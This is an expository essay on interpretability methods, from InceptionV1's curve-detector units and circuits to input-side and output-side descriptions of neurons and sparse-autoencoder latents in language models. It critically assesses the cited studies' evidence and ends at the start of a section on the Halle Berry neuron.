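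They therefore recorded the activation of 3b:379 across the dataset. It fired in about 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and stronger activations became exponentially rarer. They also looked at values before ReLU, which show whether a silent unit was close to firing. Its average was about −200. They then inspected random images from the whole range:

| Value before ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
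| Highest | Curves like those in the visualisation |
| Slightly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or at slightly the wrong orientation |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Most negative | Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation |

These images show how the unit's response declines. (After ReLU, later units receive the same signal from an opposing curve as from a blank wall.)

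To include rare strong activations, the researchers sampled the same number of images from each range of activation. One of them then labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated images. The labels separated fairly cleanly by activation, and the images labelled as curves had the highest activations.

However, many images that activated the unit had been labelled as having neither a curve nor an imperfect curve. The researchers computed images of what had contributed to those activations, found subtle curves in many of them, and concluded that the labeller had missed these. He had looked at hundreds of curves and was seeing afterimages, so he probably made some mistakes. But this method is not an independent check, because the largest contributions to 3b:379 come from earlier units for curves and lines. If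 those units responded to something that was not a curve, an image made to activate them might still show a curve.

### How much of the signal comes from curves

Because strong activations are so rare, they make up only a tiny share of the cases in which the unit fires. A sceptic could say that a unit which usually fires weakly, often for no obvious curve, is not really a curve detector. The researchers replied by weighting each case by its activation, which gives its contribution to the average, or expected, activation:

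E[a] = Σ a · P(a)

P(a) is the share of cases in which the activation is a. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 in 90 per cent of cases, 1 in 9 per cent and 20 in the remaining 1 per cent. Its expected activation is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.29. The cases with an activation of 20 contribute 0.20 of this, or 69 per cent.

For 3b:379, images labelled as curves or imperfect curves contribute 55 per cent of the expected activation, and images with other labels contribute the remaining 45 per cent. The researchers consider the 55 per cent a conservative estimate and think the rest may come from labelling errors and from noisy images that make the unit misfire. They could be right, but with the current labels, the result is compatible with curves being the unit's main stimulus and is much weaker evidence that they are its only one.

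The measure is also meant to approximate how much different activations affect the rest of the network. A later unit with weight w adds wa to its own sum, so each kind of image contributes the same share to that term's average as it does to E[a]. The approximation may fail after this step, because the later unit may fire only if its sum passes a threshold, in which case many weak activations might have no effect. The researchers mention that some layers pass on only the highest of several neighbouring values, which would make strong activations more important than the 55 per cent suggests. But later units may also rely on weak activations, as in the shading network. We cannot determine which is true by counting the unit's own activations.

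### Drawn curves and angles

Clear curves are rare in the dataset, and the photographs are not labelled with radius or orientation. The researchers therefore drew their own simple curves, a technique borrowed from experiments on the visual cortex. They varied the radius and orientation and recorded the activation for each combination. The best drawings activated units by up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset and had about the same orientation and curvature as the visualisations.

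The drawings supported the claim of generality. A unit's activation depended on orientation but tolerated a wide range of radii, and changing the colour of the curve or filling in the shape made little difference. But tiny changes in radius or orientation sometimes changed the activation dramatically. The researchers acknowledged this fragility and suspected that changing individual pixels could have worse effects.

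Because the units tolerate large radii, they also respond somewhat to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius. They might therefore respond to any shape with the right orientation, so the researchers tested them with drawings of angles. An angle partly activated a unit if either side lined up with part of the preferred curve, and activated it most strongly if both did. As the researchers gradually rounded the corner into an arc, the activation rose at every stage. An angle is therefore a partial match for the curve rather than a second preferred stimulus. This is good evidence that, among simple shapes, the units detect only curves, though no set of drawings could cover every shape that occurs in photographs.

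### How the network builds a curve detector

The experiments so far treat g as a black box. Its workings are the subject of Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter describes the main sequence:

1. Gabor filters, which respond to short stripes or edges at particular angles, combine into rough line detectors.
2. The rough line detectors combine into line detectors and early curve detectors.
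3. The line detectors and early curve detectors combine into the curve detectors in 3b.

At each stage, the positive weights lie along the shape that the later unit detects. "Zoom In" shows this for an early curve unit and a later one with the same orientation. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects them, and its positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights and zeros. If the earlier unit detects a small piece of curve at any point along this shape, it excites the later unit. Early curve units with the opposite orientation inhibit the later unit at every point.

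If the early unit's orientation differs slightly from the later unit's, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two agree better. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the later unit's orientation, which Olah and his co-authors call equivariance. Someone who understands the circuit for one curve unit therefore roughly understands the circuits for the other nine. According to Shah, equivariance reduces the amount that needs explaining by a factor of about 50.

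Knowing how the units work also helps to explain some of the drawing results. A straight edge excites some of the same line units as a curve does, so it should activate a curve unit weakly. The researchers could therefore describe weak responses to edges and angles as consequences of the procedure, which a visualisation or a set of photographs would not have shown.

### Writing the weights by hand

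If the description of the circuit is right, someone should be able to use it to build curve detectors without training a network. Olah wrote the first version of a network built this way, and Cammarata extended it. A small program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the total was around 50,000 parameters, and one author chose the values without looking at those of InceptionV1.

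*Curve Circuits* compares the artificial units with the natural ones on drawn curves and finds that their activations are approximately the same across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, because nobody could choose the weights by hand from a vague account of how lines become curves.

The test alone does not show which procedure InceptionV1 uses, because many different procedures can detect a drawn curve, just as both procedures for XOR gave the right answers. The success of the artificial units shows that the proposed procedure is sufficient, and the reason to think that InceptionV1 uses it is that its weights have the same pattern. The test supports this explanation because the weights alone would leave open whether the researchers had overlooked an essential step.

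The researchers also reproduced only part of the units' behaviour. Shah notes that the artificial detectors, unlike the originals, were not robust to colours and textures. This robustness was part of the units' generality, so the procedure explains why they respond to a clean curve but not how they find one in a photograph of fur or foliage. Some of the small weights that Olah and his co-authors did not understand may help them do this.

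For the same reason, the drawn curves are a poor guide to how accurately InceptionV1 would classify photographs if the artificial units replaced its own. *Image Model Interpretability* lists as open research problems how well researchers can hand-code curve detectors, whether they can include colour, and how much performance they can recover. A drop in accuracy after the replacement would show that the network depends on something the artificial units lack. If accuracy did not drop, the artificial units would be good enough substitutes, but this would not explain what later units do with their signals.

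### What later units do with the curves

The group gave the least attention to this last question, how later layers use the curve units. Its three detailed publications on curves cover the behaviour of the units, the circuits that build them, and comparisons between models. Olah and colleagues discuss downstream use only briefly, reporting that the next layer uses the curve units mainly to build detectors for complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, and that the curve units also have many smaller connections to other units.

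This is evidence about the projective field, and it is plausible because we would expect curve units of every orientation to excite a circle unit, each at the matching point on the circle. But the account depends on the names of the later units, which researchers mostly chose by looking at what activates them. Such names can be uncertain. For example, unit 4a:406 in the next layer at first seemed to be another curve detector, with confusing responses at two other angles. Using photographs, the researchers found that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. They decided that "tilted 3d circle detector" was a better name, but said that this was partly a matter of judgement.

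Interventions would provide stronger evidence. If circle units depend on the curve units, ablating all ten curve units should weaken the circle units' response to circles much more than it weakens most other units' responses to their preferred stimuli. Ablating just one might have little effect, because neighbouring units respond to overlapping ranges of orientation. The same researchers had done this kind of experiment on another circuit in the network, where removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right.

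A curious detail of the visualisations shows why downstream evidence is needed. They contain many small lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call combing. These lines really do increase the activation, so a causal account of the unit has to include them. The researchers suggested several explanations:

- Many important curves in the modern world have such lines, for example wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim.
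- The network may use the curve units to detect fur in some contexts.
- The lines may provide the contrast that the unit needs on either side of the curve.
- The response may be a side effect of a convenient way to build line and curve detectors.

If fur explains the combing, then combing is part of what the units contribute to the network. If combing is a side effect of how the units are built, the lines affect the activation but have no function of their own. The visualisation would look the same in both cases, so researchers would have to find out whether later units benefit from the extra activation.

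### Curves that no single neuron represents

The ten units do not quite cover all orientations. The follow-up article reported two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons partly fill these gaps by responding to curves at two very different orientations. These double curve detectors could be examples of superposition.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. She sampled photographs from ten equal intervals of each latent's activation to avoid relying on the strongest examples, and tested the curve latents with the same kind of drawings as before. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations that no single neuron responded to.

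One double curve neuron split mainly into three latents, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on large latent values. The double latent's highest activation fell and the single latents' highest activations rose, which supports her suspicion. She describes the paper as a very early report based on examples and does not claim to have shown systematically that the pattern is general.

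These latents show that listing neurons one by one can miss information in the layer, but not how many curve features there are. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, argue in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) that both the neurons and the latents give a "fractured view" of a single structure. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder but groups its latents into blocks. It limits how many blocks can be active at once but lets the values within an active block vary freely. An ordinary sparse autoencoder tends to assign a separate latent to each narrow range of orientations, whereas a block can stay active for all curves and indicate the orientation by the pattern of its values.

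They allowed each block 16 values, and one block covered every orientation. As a drawn curve rotates through the angle θ, this block's contribution to the layer's activations changes smoothly and returns to where it started after a full turn. Its variation around the average is a sum of waves:

m(θ) = Σ (pₖ cos kθ + qₖ sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The vectors pₖ and qₖ give the directions in which the activations vary. The first wave accounts for 59 per cent of the variance and distinguishes all orientations. The second accounts for 18 per cent and is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation. The third accounts for 12 per cent and repeats every 120 degrees. Fel and his co-authors use the second wave to explain why some curve neurons respond the same way to opposite orientations.

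If this is right, a single number is too small a unit for explaining curves. The ten neurons would be more like the shading network's orientation units, which together specify a continuous quantity, than like ten separate detectors. Fel and colleagues go further and say that having multiple curve latents is an artefact of the method, not a property of the network. Their evidence from InceptionV1 concerns how its activations vary with the drawings. It shows that one block can describe the curves compactly, but later layers may not use the activations that way. A more direct test would keep the image the same and change the block's values from those for one orientation to those for another. If later units use the block as a continuous code for orientation, they should respond as if the curve had rotated.

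## What activates a language-model unit and what the unit does

It was hard to tell what InceptionV1's curve units contribute because they send signals to other units that also need explaining. Units in the middle layers of a language model pose the same problem, but the model's final output consists of words. Researchers can therefore describe in ordinary words both what activates a unit and some of its effects, and compare the two.

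What activates a unit may differ from what the unit does. The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a hypothetical unit that fires on dangerous requests, such as a request for help building a bomb, and makes the model more likely to refuse. Someone who saw only the passages that activate this unit would call it a detector of dangerous requests, while someone who saw only its effects would call it a refusal unit.

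A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Most research on single units concerns the latents of sparse autoencoders or the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each position separately.

### Passages instead of pictures

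The textual counterpart of a picture is a set of passages that strongly activate a unit. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 MLP neurons, so nobody could read the passages for all of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the work to a newer model, GPT-4:

1. They ran text through GPT-2 XL and collected the passages that activated each neuron most.
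2. GPT-4 received these passages, with the activations marked, and wrote a short description of what they had in common.
3. GPT-4 then received only the description and some passages, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
4. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by humans.

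The score concerns only g, the function from the input to the unit. OpenAI acknowledged this with the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might lead later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would predict its activations equally well in both cases.

Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes an alternative score that Bills and colleagues mostly avoided because it takes a lot of computation. The score measures how much the model's output changes when the neuron's activations are replaced with the predicted ones, compared with when they are replaced with the neuron's average. As in the similar test by Oikarinen and Weng, a description still gets credit only for predicting the activation.

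The correlation score also penalises overly broad descriptions too little. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" fits every passage that activates the unit, and a small sample of other text may not contain "stop", in which case the score would not reveal the mistake.

Researchers have since improved the descriptions but often kept this kind of score. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) write several descriptions for each polysemantic neuron and revise each one according to how well it predicts activations. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in two smaller models. In one layer of Llama, revision raised the average score from 0.453 to 0.508. The method improves descriptions of what activates a neuron but adds nothing to Bills and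 colleagues' account of the neuron's effects.

### How the dataset changes the description

Top-activating passages can only come from the text that researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much this matters in BERT, an earlier language model. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and ranked them by how strongly they activated units in the last layer.

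The sentences that most activated unit 221 differed by source. In questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each source alone would have suggested a clear description of the unit, which the other two would have contradicted.

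Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set came from the top of a ranking or was random.

| Sets of sentences | Share in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

Each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the arrangement of sentences in BERT's activation space, where each collection occupies its own region and similar sentences within a region lie close together. The top sentences along almost any direction will therefore resemble one another, as with Szegedy and colleagues' images, but what they share depends on the region.

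Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs within a single collection, and for 7.4 per cent in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Some units do seem to track a word's frequency across different kinds of text, but a trend in one collection is weak evidence for a trend in another.

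The comparison with random directions may not hold for MLP neurons. The units in this study were single coordinates of a layer's output, and no function like ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. The dependence on the dataset is a more general problem, because any method that relies on top-activating passages misses the kinds of text that the dataset lacks.

Selecting units by their effects may reduce the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token, and argues that such neurons are likely to behave consistently across contexts. The passages that most strongly activated each neuron it examined came from at least two kinds of text. The paper concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

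### Whether the described neurons affect the concept

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the descriptions by Bills and colleagues in two ways. They first tested how well the descriptions matched the inputs that activate each neuron, using a sample of 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. On average, 64 per cent of the test strings that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50 per cent of the strings that activated it fitted the description. A neuron described as "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

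Such errors are compatible with a high score. In their example, a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score came from ten passages, five with strong activations and five random ones. If a share p of all passages contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages reveals the error is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 0.5 per cent, so the description will almost always get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong.

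The second test used interchange interventions to check whether a neuron causally affects the model's output. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. In the intervention, the model processes this prompt with one neuron set to the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to 2001. The researchers ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, with tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital.

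The researchers also swapped many neurons at once, because one neuron may have little effect alone. Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Knowing which neurons GPT-4 had described as responding to locations would therefore not have helped someone edit what the model does with locations.

What activates a neuron can still be some guide to its effects. The researchers also tried a simpler rule, choosing neurons that fired on the relevant tokens in the test prompts and little on other tokens. This rule uses only activations, yet it did far better than the descriptions, though it had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that ranked highest by this rule accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect. This suggests that the written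 descriptions did worse partly because they were inaccurate even about activations.

Even an accurate description of what activates a neuron would not fully explain what the neuron does. Huang and colleagues point out that a first-layer neuron may fire to register a number, while a middle-layer neuron may fire to compare two numbers, and "numerical values" could describe both. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as predicted. This could mean that the neurons have no such role or that they share it with many others.

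### Describing a unit by the words it promotes

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) present two methods for describing what a unit does to the output, rather than what activates it.

The first, vocabulary projection, uses only weights. When a unit fires, it adds a multiple of a fixed direction v to the residual stream. The model's last step normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token, to get the logits. The researchers apply this last step to the unit's direction alone:

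w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Each entry of w indicates how strongly the unit's direction promotes or suppresses one token. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, receives the 50 tokens with the highest entries and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description.

The projection ignores the computation between the unit and the last step. If an early unit works by activating later units, its direction may not favour any coherent set of tokens. As expected, this method's descriptions were worse in early layers than in later ones.

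The second method, token change, runs the whole model. The researchers take 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, record all the logits, then fix the unit's activation at a high value m and record the logits again. For each token t they compute

Δ(t) = average of (logit of t with the unit at m − logit of t normally)

GPT-4o mini then describes the tokens that changed most. This method includes effects that pass through later layers. It is also an intervention, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe vocabulary projection as correlative.

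They compared both methods with descriptions from top-activating passages, using 40 latents per layer from each of several sparse autoencoders and 80 neurons per layer from one model. This gave 4,160 units in Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 in Llama-3.1 8B, 2,880 in GPT-2 small and 2,560 in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions.

Each description went through two tests. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five sentences than on the other five.

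For the output test, the researchers had the model continue open-ended prompts such as "I think" while steering it with the described unit or one of two random units, at four strengths each. They then gave a language model the description and had it pick which of the three sets of texts matched. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test before the slash and the output test after it. The last column covers descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote from the raw data of all three methods.

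| Units | Top-activating passages | Vocabulary projection | Token change | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, residual-stream latents | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 |
| Gemma-2, MLP latents | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1, residual-stream latents | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, MLP neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

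Passages did best on the input test in every case, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues say. Their claim that the two output-side methods did best on the output test in every case is wrong for the Llama-3.1 latents, where vocabulary projection scored 7.6 points below passages and token change was level with them. They also say the margins were often 15 to 30 points, but margins that large occurred only on the input test. On the output test, the biggest advantage over passages was about 9 points.

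Combining all three methods clearly improved the descriptions for Gemma-2 on both tests. For the Llama neurons, the combined descriptions did worse on the output test than either output-side method alone. These results are good evidence that input-side and output-side descriptions carry different information, but how much an output-side description adds depends heavily on the model and the kind of unit.

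The figures for passages in the two MLP rows may be the most informative. Descriptions of what activates these units were barely better than guessing at identifying what the units do under steering, at 35.1 and 36.9 per cent. The output-side descriptions did only moderately better, perhaps because MLP layers change the residual stream gradually and single units are hard to steer with.

The input scores are hard to compare between rows. A latent that stays at zero on all ten sentences fails the test, while a neuron that is almost never exactly zero would pass about half the time by chance. This probably explains some of the gap between 30.3 and 85.6 per cent.

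### A unit for "trade war"

One unit in the study activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When researchers amplify it, the model produces more words related to war. Readers would miss this effect if the unit were labelled "business competition", and might think it concerned battles if it were labelled "war". The activating sentences and the effect on output together suggest that the unit promotes "war" in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

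This applies the definition of a functional role, by causes and effects, to a real unit. The combined description is still a hypothesis based on reading two lists. A direct test would be to ablate the unit and check whether "war" becomes less likely in sentences such as "The two companies entered a bidding …" but stays as likely in sentences about armies.

Another example in the blog post is a latent that responds to "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes "week", "day" and "year". The post suggests that this latent helps produce phrases such as "election year".

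To see how often the two sides diverge, the researchers compared descriptions from passages and from vocabulary projection for 100 latents in Gemma-2:

- In 41 per cent of cases, the descriptions were similar.
- In 23 per cent, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as with "election year".
- In 23 per cent, the output-side description was more general or abstract.
- In 13 per cent, they had no clear relation.

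The percentages probably do not hold for latents in general, because they cover only descriptions that had passed both tests. Still, for a large minority of these latents, the passages that activate them would have given a fair idea of the words they promote.

Describing a unit by its effect on the output can also help to find inputs that activate it. In some of the autoencoders for Gemma-2, up to 29 per cent of the latents were "dead", meaning that they never fired on the dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead latents and built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. Of the residual-stream latents, 62 per cent fired on at least one prompt, as did 9.1 per cent of the MLP latents. Most of these successes came from prompts with only a start-of-text marker and one token. It is debatable whether such a short prompt is a normal input for the model.

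### Comparing a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights

A neuron in an MLP layer reads from the residual stream and writes back to it, so its incoming and outgoing weights are lists of the same length and researchers can compare them directly. The usual measure is the cosine similarity:

cos(w_in, w_out) = (w_in · w_out) / (|w_in| |w_out|)

For a simple ReLU neuron, a value near 1 means that the neuron strengthens the direction it responds to, and a value near −1 means that the neuron weakens that direction. A value near 0 means that the neuron responds to one direction and writes to a different one.

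Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, sort research on neurons into input-centred, output-centred and input-output analyses, and note that the last kind is rare. They apply it to OLMo-7B, which like many current models has gated neurons. A gated neuron has two sets of incoming weights, and its activation is

a = swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), where swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The neuron adds a · w_out to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w_out is its output weight vector. Unlike a ReLU neuron, it can have a negative activation, in which case it subtracts a multiple of w_out.

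In one neuron in the last layer, w_out closely matches the direction for the token "again", while w_gate and w_in both match the opposite direction. Because w_gate and w_in are similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected their dot products with the input to usually have the same sign, which would make the activation positive. They checked this on about 20 million tokens of text.

| w_gate · x | w_in · x | Effect on "again" | Share of cases | What the strongest examples have in common |
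|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | lowers it | 67.7% | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| negative | negative | raises it | 17.3% | "Again" is the next word or a plausible one |
| positive | positive | raises it | 15% with the row below | Nothing obvious |
| negative | positive | lowers it | see the row above | Nothing obvious |

The prediction from the weights was wrong, since the activation is usually negative. But the researchers had learned from the weights what to look for. When both products are negative, the residual stream already favours "again", and the neuron makes it even more likely.

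A list of top-activating passages would not have shown the neuron's most intelligible contribution, which occurs at moderate activations, as with the shading network's hidden units. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so the activation is at most 0.28 times the size of w_in · x when both products are negative, but has no such limit when both are positive. The strongest positive activations therefore come from the case where both are positive, which has no visible pattern, and include one on "door" and one on "volcanoes". Gerstner and Schütze do not explain the most frequent case. The neuron may make "again" less likely where another adverb fits better, but nobody has tested this.

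Automated methods can also describe a latent using its weights instead of passages of text. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Its method, WeightLens, compares a latent's incoming weights with the directions of all input tokens and with the outgoing directions of latents in earlier layers, and selects only unusually strong matches. It then runs each candidate token through the model and keeps those that activate the latent. It can also add to the description the tokens that the latent's outgoing direction promotes, but it cannot check these.

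They report that these descriptions match or exceed earlier ones for latents that respond to particular tokens. They also warn that weights alone can be misleading for latents that depend on context, because a strong connection has no effect on a given text if the earlier latent is inactive. The "again" neuron illustrates the same risk.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

For some units, neither a list of the passages that activate them nor a list of the words they promote would reveal their role. Suppose a model has two possible next tokens, A and B, and a residual stream with three coordinates. A's logit comes from the first coordinate, B's comes from the second, and neither comes from the third. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by its length and multiplies the result by 3.

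If the residual stream is (3, 0, 0), its length is 3 and the logits are 3 for A and 0 for B. The probability of A is e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 95 per cent. Suppose a unit adds 4 to the third coordinate. The length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, so A's logit falls to 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 and its probability to about 86 per cent. The unit has made the model less confident without directly promoting either token.

Vocabulary projection gives zero for both tokens because neither uses the third coordinate. Token change would show A's logit falling on this prompt and B's falling on a prompt where B leads, so the average over many prompts might not suggest any subject. The unit could activate on a recipe, a poem and a court report if all they share is that the model would otherwise give its top prediction for the next word too high a probability.

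Real models contain neurons like this. Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues described them in 2024, in research that Gerstner and Schütze cite as an example of output-centred analysis. These neurons have unusually large outgoing weights but hardly change any token's logit directly, which suggests that they do something other than promote words.

The researchers then ablated the neurons in two ways, once letting the normalisation adjust and once holding it fixed. In the toy model, ablating the unit returns A's probability to 95 per cent if the length can change, but has no effect if the length is held at 5. Such a difference shows that a neuron acts through the normalisation. To find this role, the researchers had to suspect a mechanism and measure the spread of the probabilities, which they would have had no reason to do if they were only searching for a shared topic.

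### Whether steering shows what a unit normally does

Token change and the output test both fix a unit at a high value and observe the result. The unit may never reach that value in ordinary text, so the effect may not be part of what it normally does. Suppose that a unit's activation, a, lies between 0 and 5 and that a later neuron computes max(0, a − 20). In normal use, the later neuron never responds to the unit. If a researcher fixes the unit at 50, the later neuron fires at 30, and the words that neuron promotes appear in the unit's description.

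The objection that changing a unit's activation can push it to extremes is sound, and feature visualisation faces a similar objection because it pushes the input to extremes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find a strength for the change that has an effect without ruining the text. They chose strengths that moved the next-token probabilities by a set amount. This makes the effects of different units comparable in size, but units with weak effects have to be pushed further to reach that amount, so they may receive the most unnatural values.

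The output test also used an unnatural context. The researchers held each unit at its raised value at every position, after prompts such as "I think". The "trade war" unit normally fires where the text is about business. Without that context, steering can show that the unit promotes "war", but not that the war is usually a trade war.

The output test is also partly circular for token change, because it uses steering to grade descriptions that were themselves derived from steering. A description of an artificial effect could therefore pass. Vocabulary projection does not use steering, yet it beat passages on the output test in three of the four rows. This suggests that the output-side methods find real effects, though only a test at normal activations could confirm it.

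Interchange interventions come closer to such a test. Huang and colleagues inserted values that the neurons take on real prompts. Text may still never produce that value together with the other activations, but the unit at least stays within its normal range. A researcher could also steer at several strengths, starting within the normal range, and check whether the same words become more likely at each strength. If "war" became more likely only at ten times the highest natural activation, it would not belong in the description.

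CircuitLens, the second method of Golimblevskaia and colleagues, leaves the activations unchanged. It takes a real passage and estimates how much a latent contributed to the logit of each token the model produced, multiplying the latent's activation by the effect that a small change in it would have on that logit. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that several input-side scores were negatively correlated with a score from interventions, which is another reason to measure effects separately.

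CircuitLens avoids unnatural values, but its estimate treats the model's attention and normalisation as fixed for the given passage. Holding the normalisation fixed made the confidence unit's effect disappear in the toy model, so CircuitLens would assign that unit no contribution.

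## Labels and analogies as accounts of a unit

Researchers who have studied a unit usually give it a label, a few words that classify the inputs it responds to, such as "curve detector". They often also draw an analogy, claiming that the unit is like something we already understand, such as a kind of brain cell.

Labelling a unit a "wheel detector" goes further than showing a photograph of a wheel that activates it, because the label also covers wheels that nobody has tried and so can turn out to be false. But the label is not a functional account if researchers chose it by looking only at what activates the unit.

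In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) chose labels this way for units in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They looked at feature visualisations and hundreds of stimuli that activated the units. In a sample of 50 units from one layer, they classified 76 per cent as interpretable, 18 per cent as polysemantic and 6 per cent as not yet interpretable. These figures measure how often people could name what a unit responds to, without measuring how often they knew what it contributes.

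Labels also tend to fit a unit's strongest responses best. The "East Africa neuron" in the same article fires most strongly for flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are much more common, it seems to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. (The word that activates it most appears to be "Ghana", which is in West Africa.)

### What we can infer from an analogy

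In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies as tables with two columns, one for the familiar thing (the source) and one for the thing we want to understand (the target). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains, relations across a row are likenesses or differences between the two. Relations down a column connect properties of the same thing, for example as cause and effect. The entries fall into three groups, for which John Maynard Keynes had already supplied terms:

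- The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses.
- The negative analogy consists of the known differences.
- The neutral analogy consists of properties of the source that the target may or may not share.

An argument by analogy picks something from the neutral group and concludes that the target probably has it too, or at least that this is worth testing. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a compound chemically similar to morphine. Their tails curved into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

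A long list of similarities is not enough to support an analogy's conclusion, because the similarities may be irrelevant to it. Hesse therefore required that the known similarities be causally connected, in the source, to the property we want to transfer, and that the two things have no known essential difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls both conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. The guess was reasonable even though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction, and he proposed an experiment to test it.

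When people explain a unit by analogy, the known similarities are usually in what makes it fire, and they want to infer its role. This inference needs some evidence that things in the source of the analogy that respond in this way also play that role.

### First-layer filters and simple cells

Olah and colleagues say it is widely accepted that the first layer of a vision model trained on natural images learns Gabor filters for stripes and edges. These filters' receptive fields resemble those of simple cells in the visual cortex. Researchers read a filter's pattern from its weights, but they infer a cell's pattern from its responses to spots and bars of light.

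A filter also differs from a simple cell in that it covers every position in the image, while a simple cell covers one small region and gives noisy responses. It is not yet known whether later stages use the two responses in the same way, so this belongs to the neutral analogy.

A simple cell's receptive field does not establish that the cell detects edges, because units with similar receptive fields helped the shading network to compute curvature. Arguing that first-layer filters detect edges because they resemble simple cells therefore relies on an assumption about the cells. Researchers do not need this analogy in InceptionV1, because they can follow the weights from the Gabor filters to the line detectors.

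### The Spider-Man unit and the Halle Berry neuron

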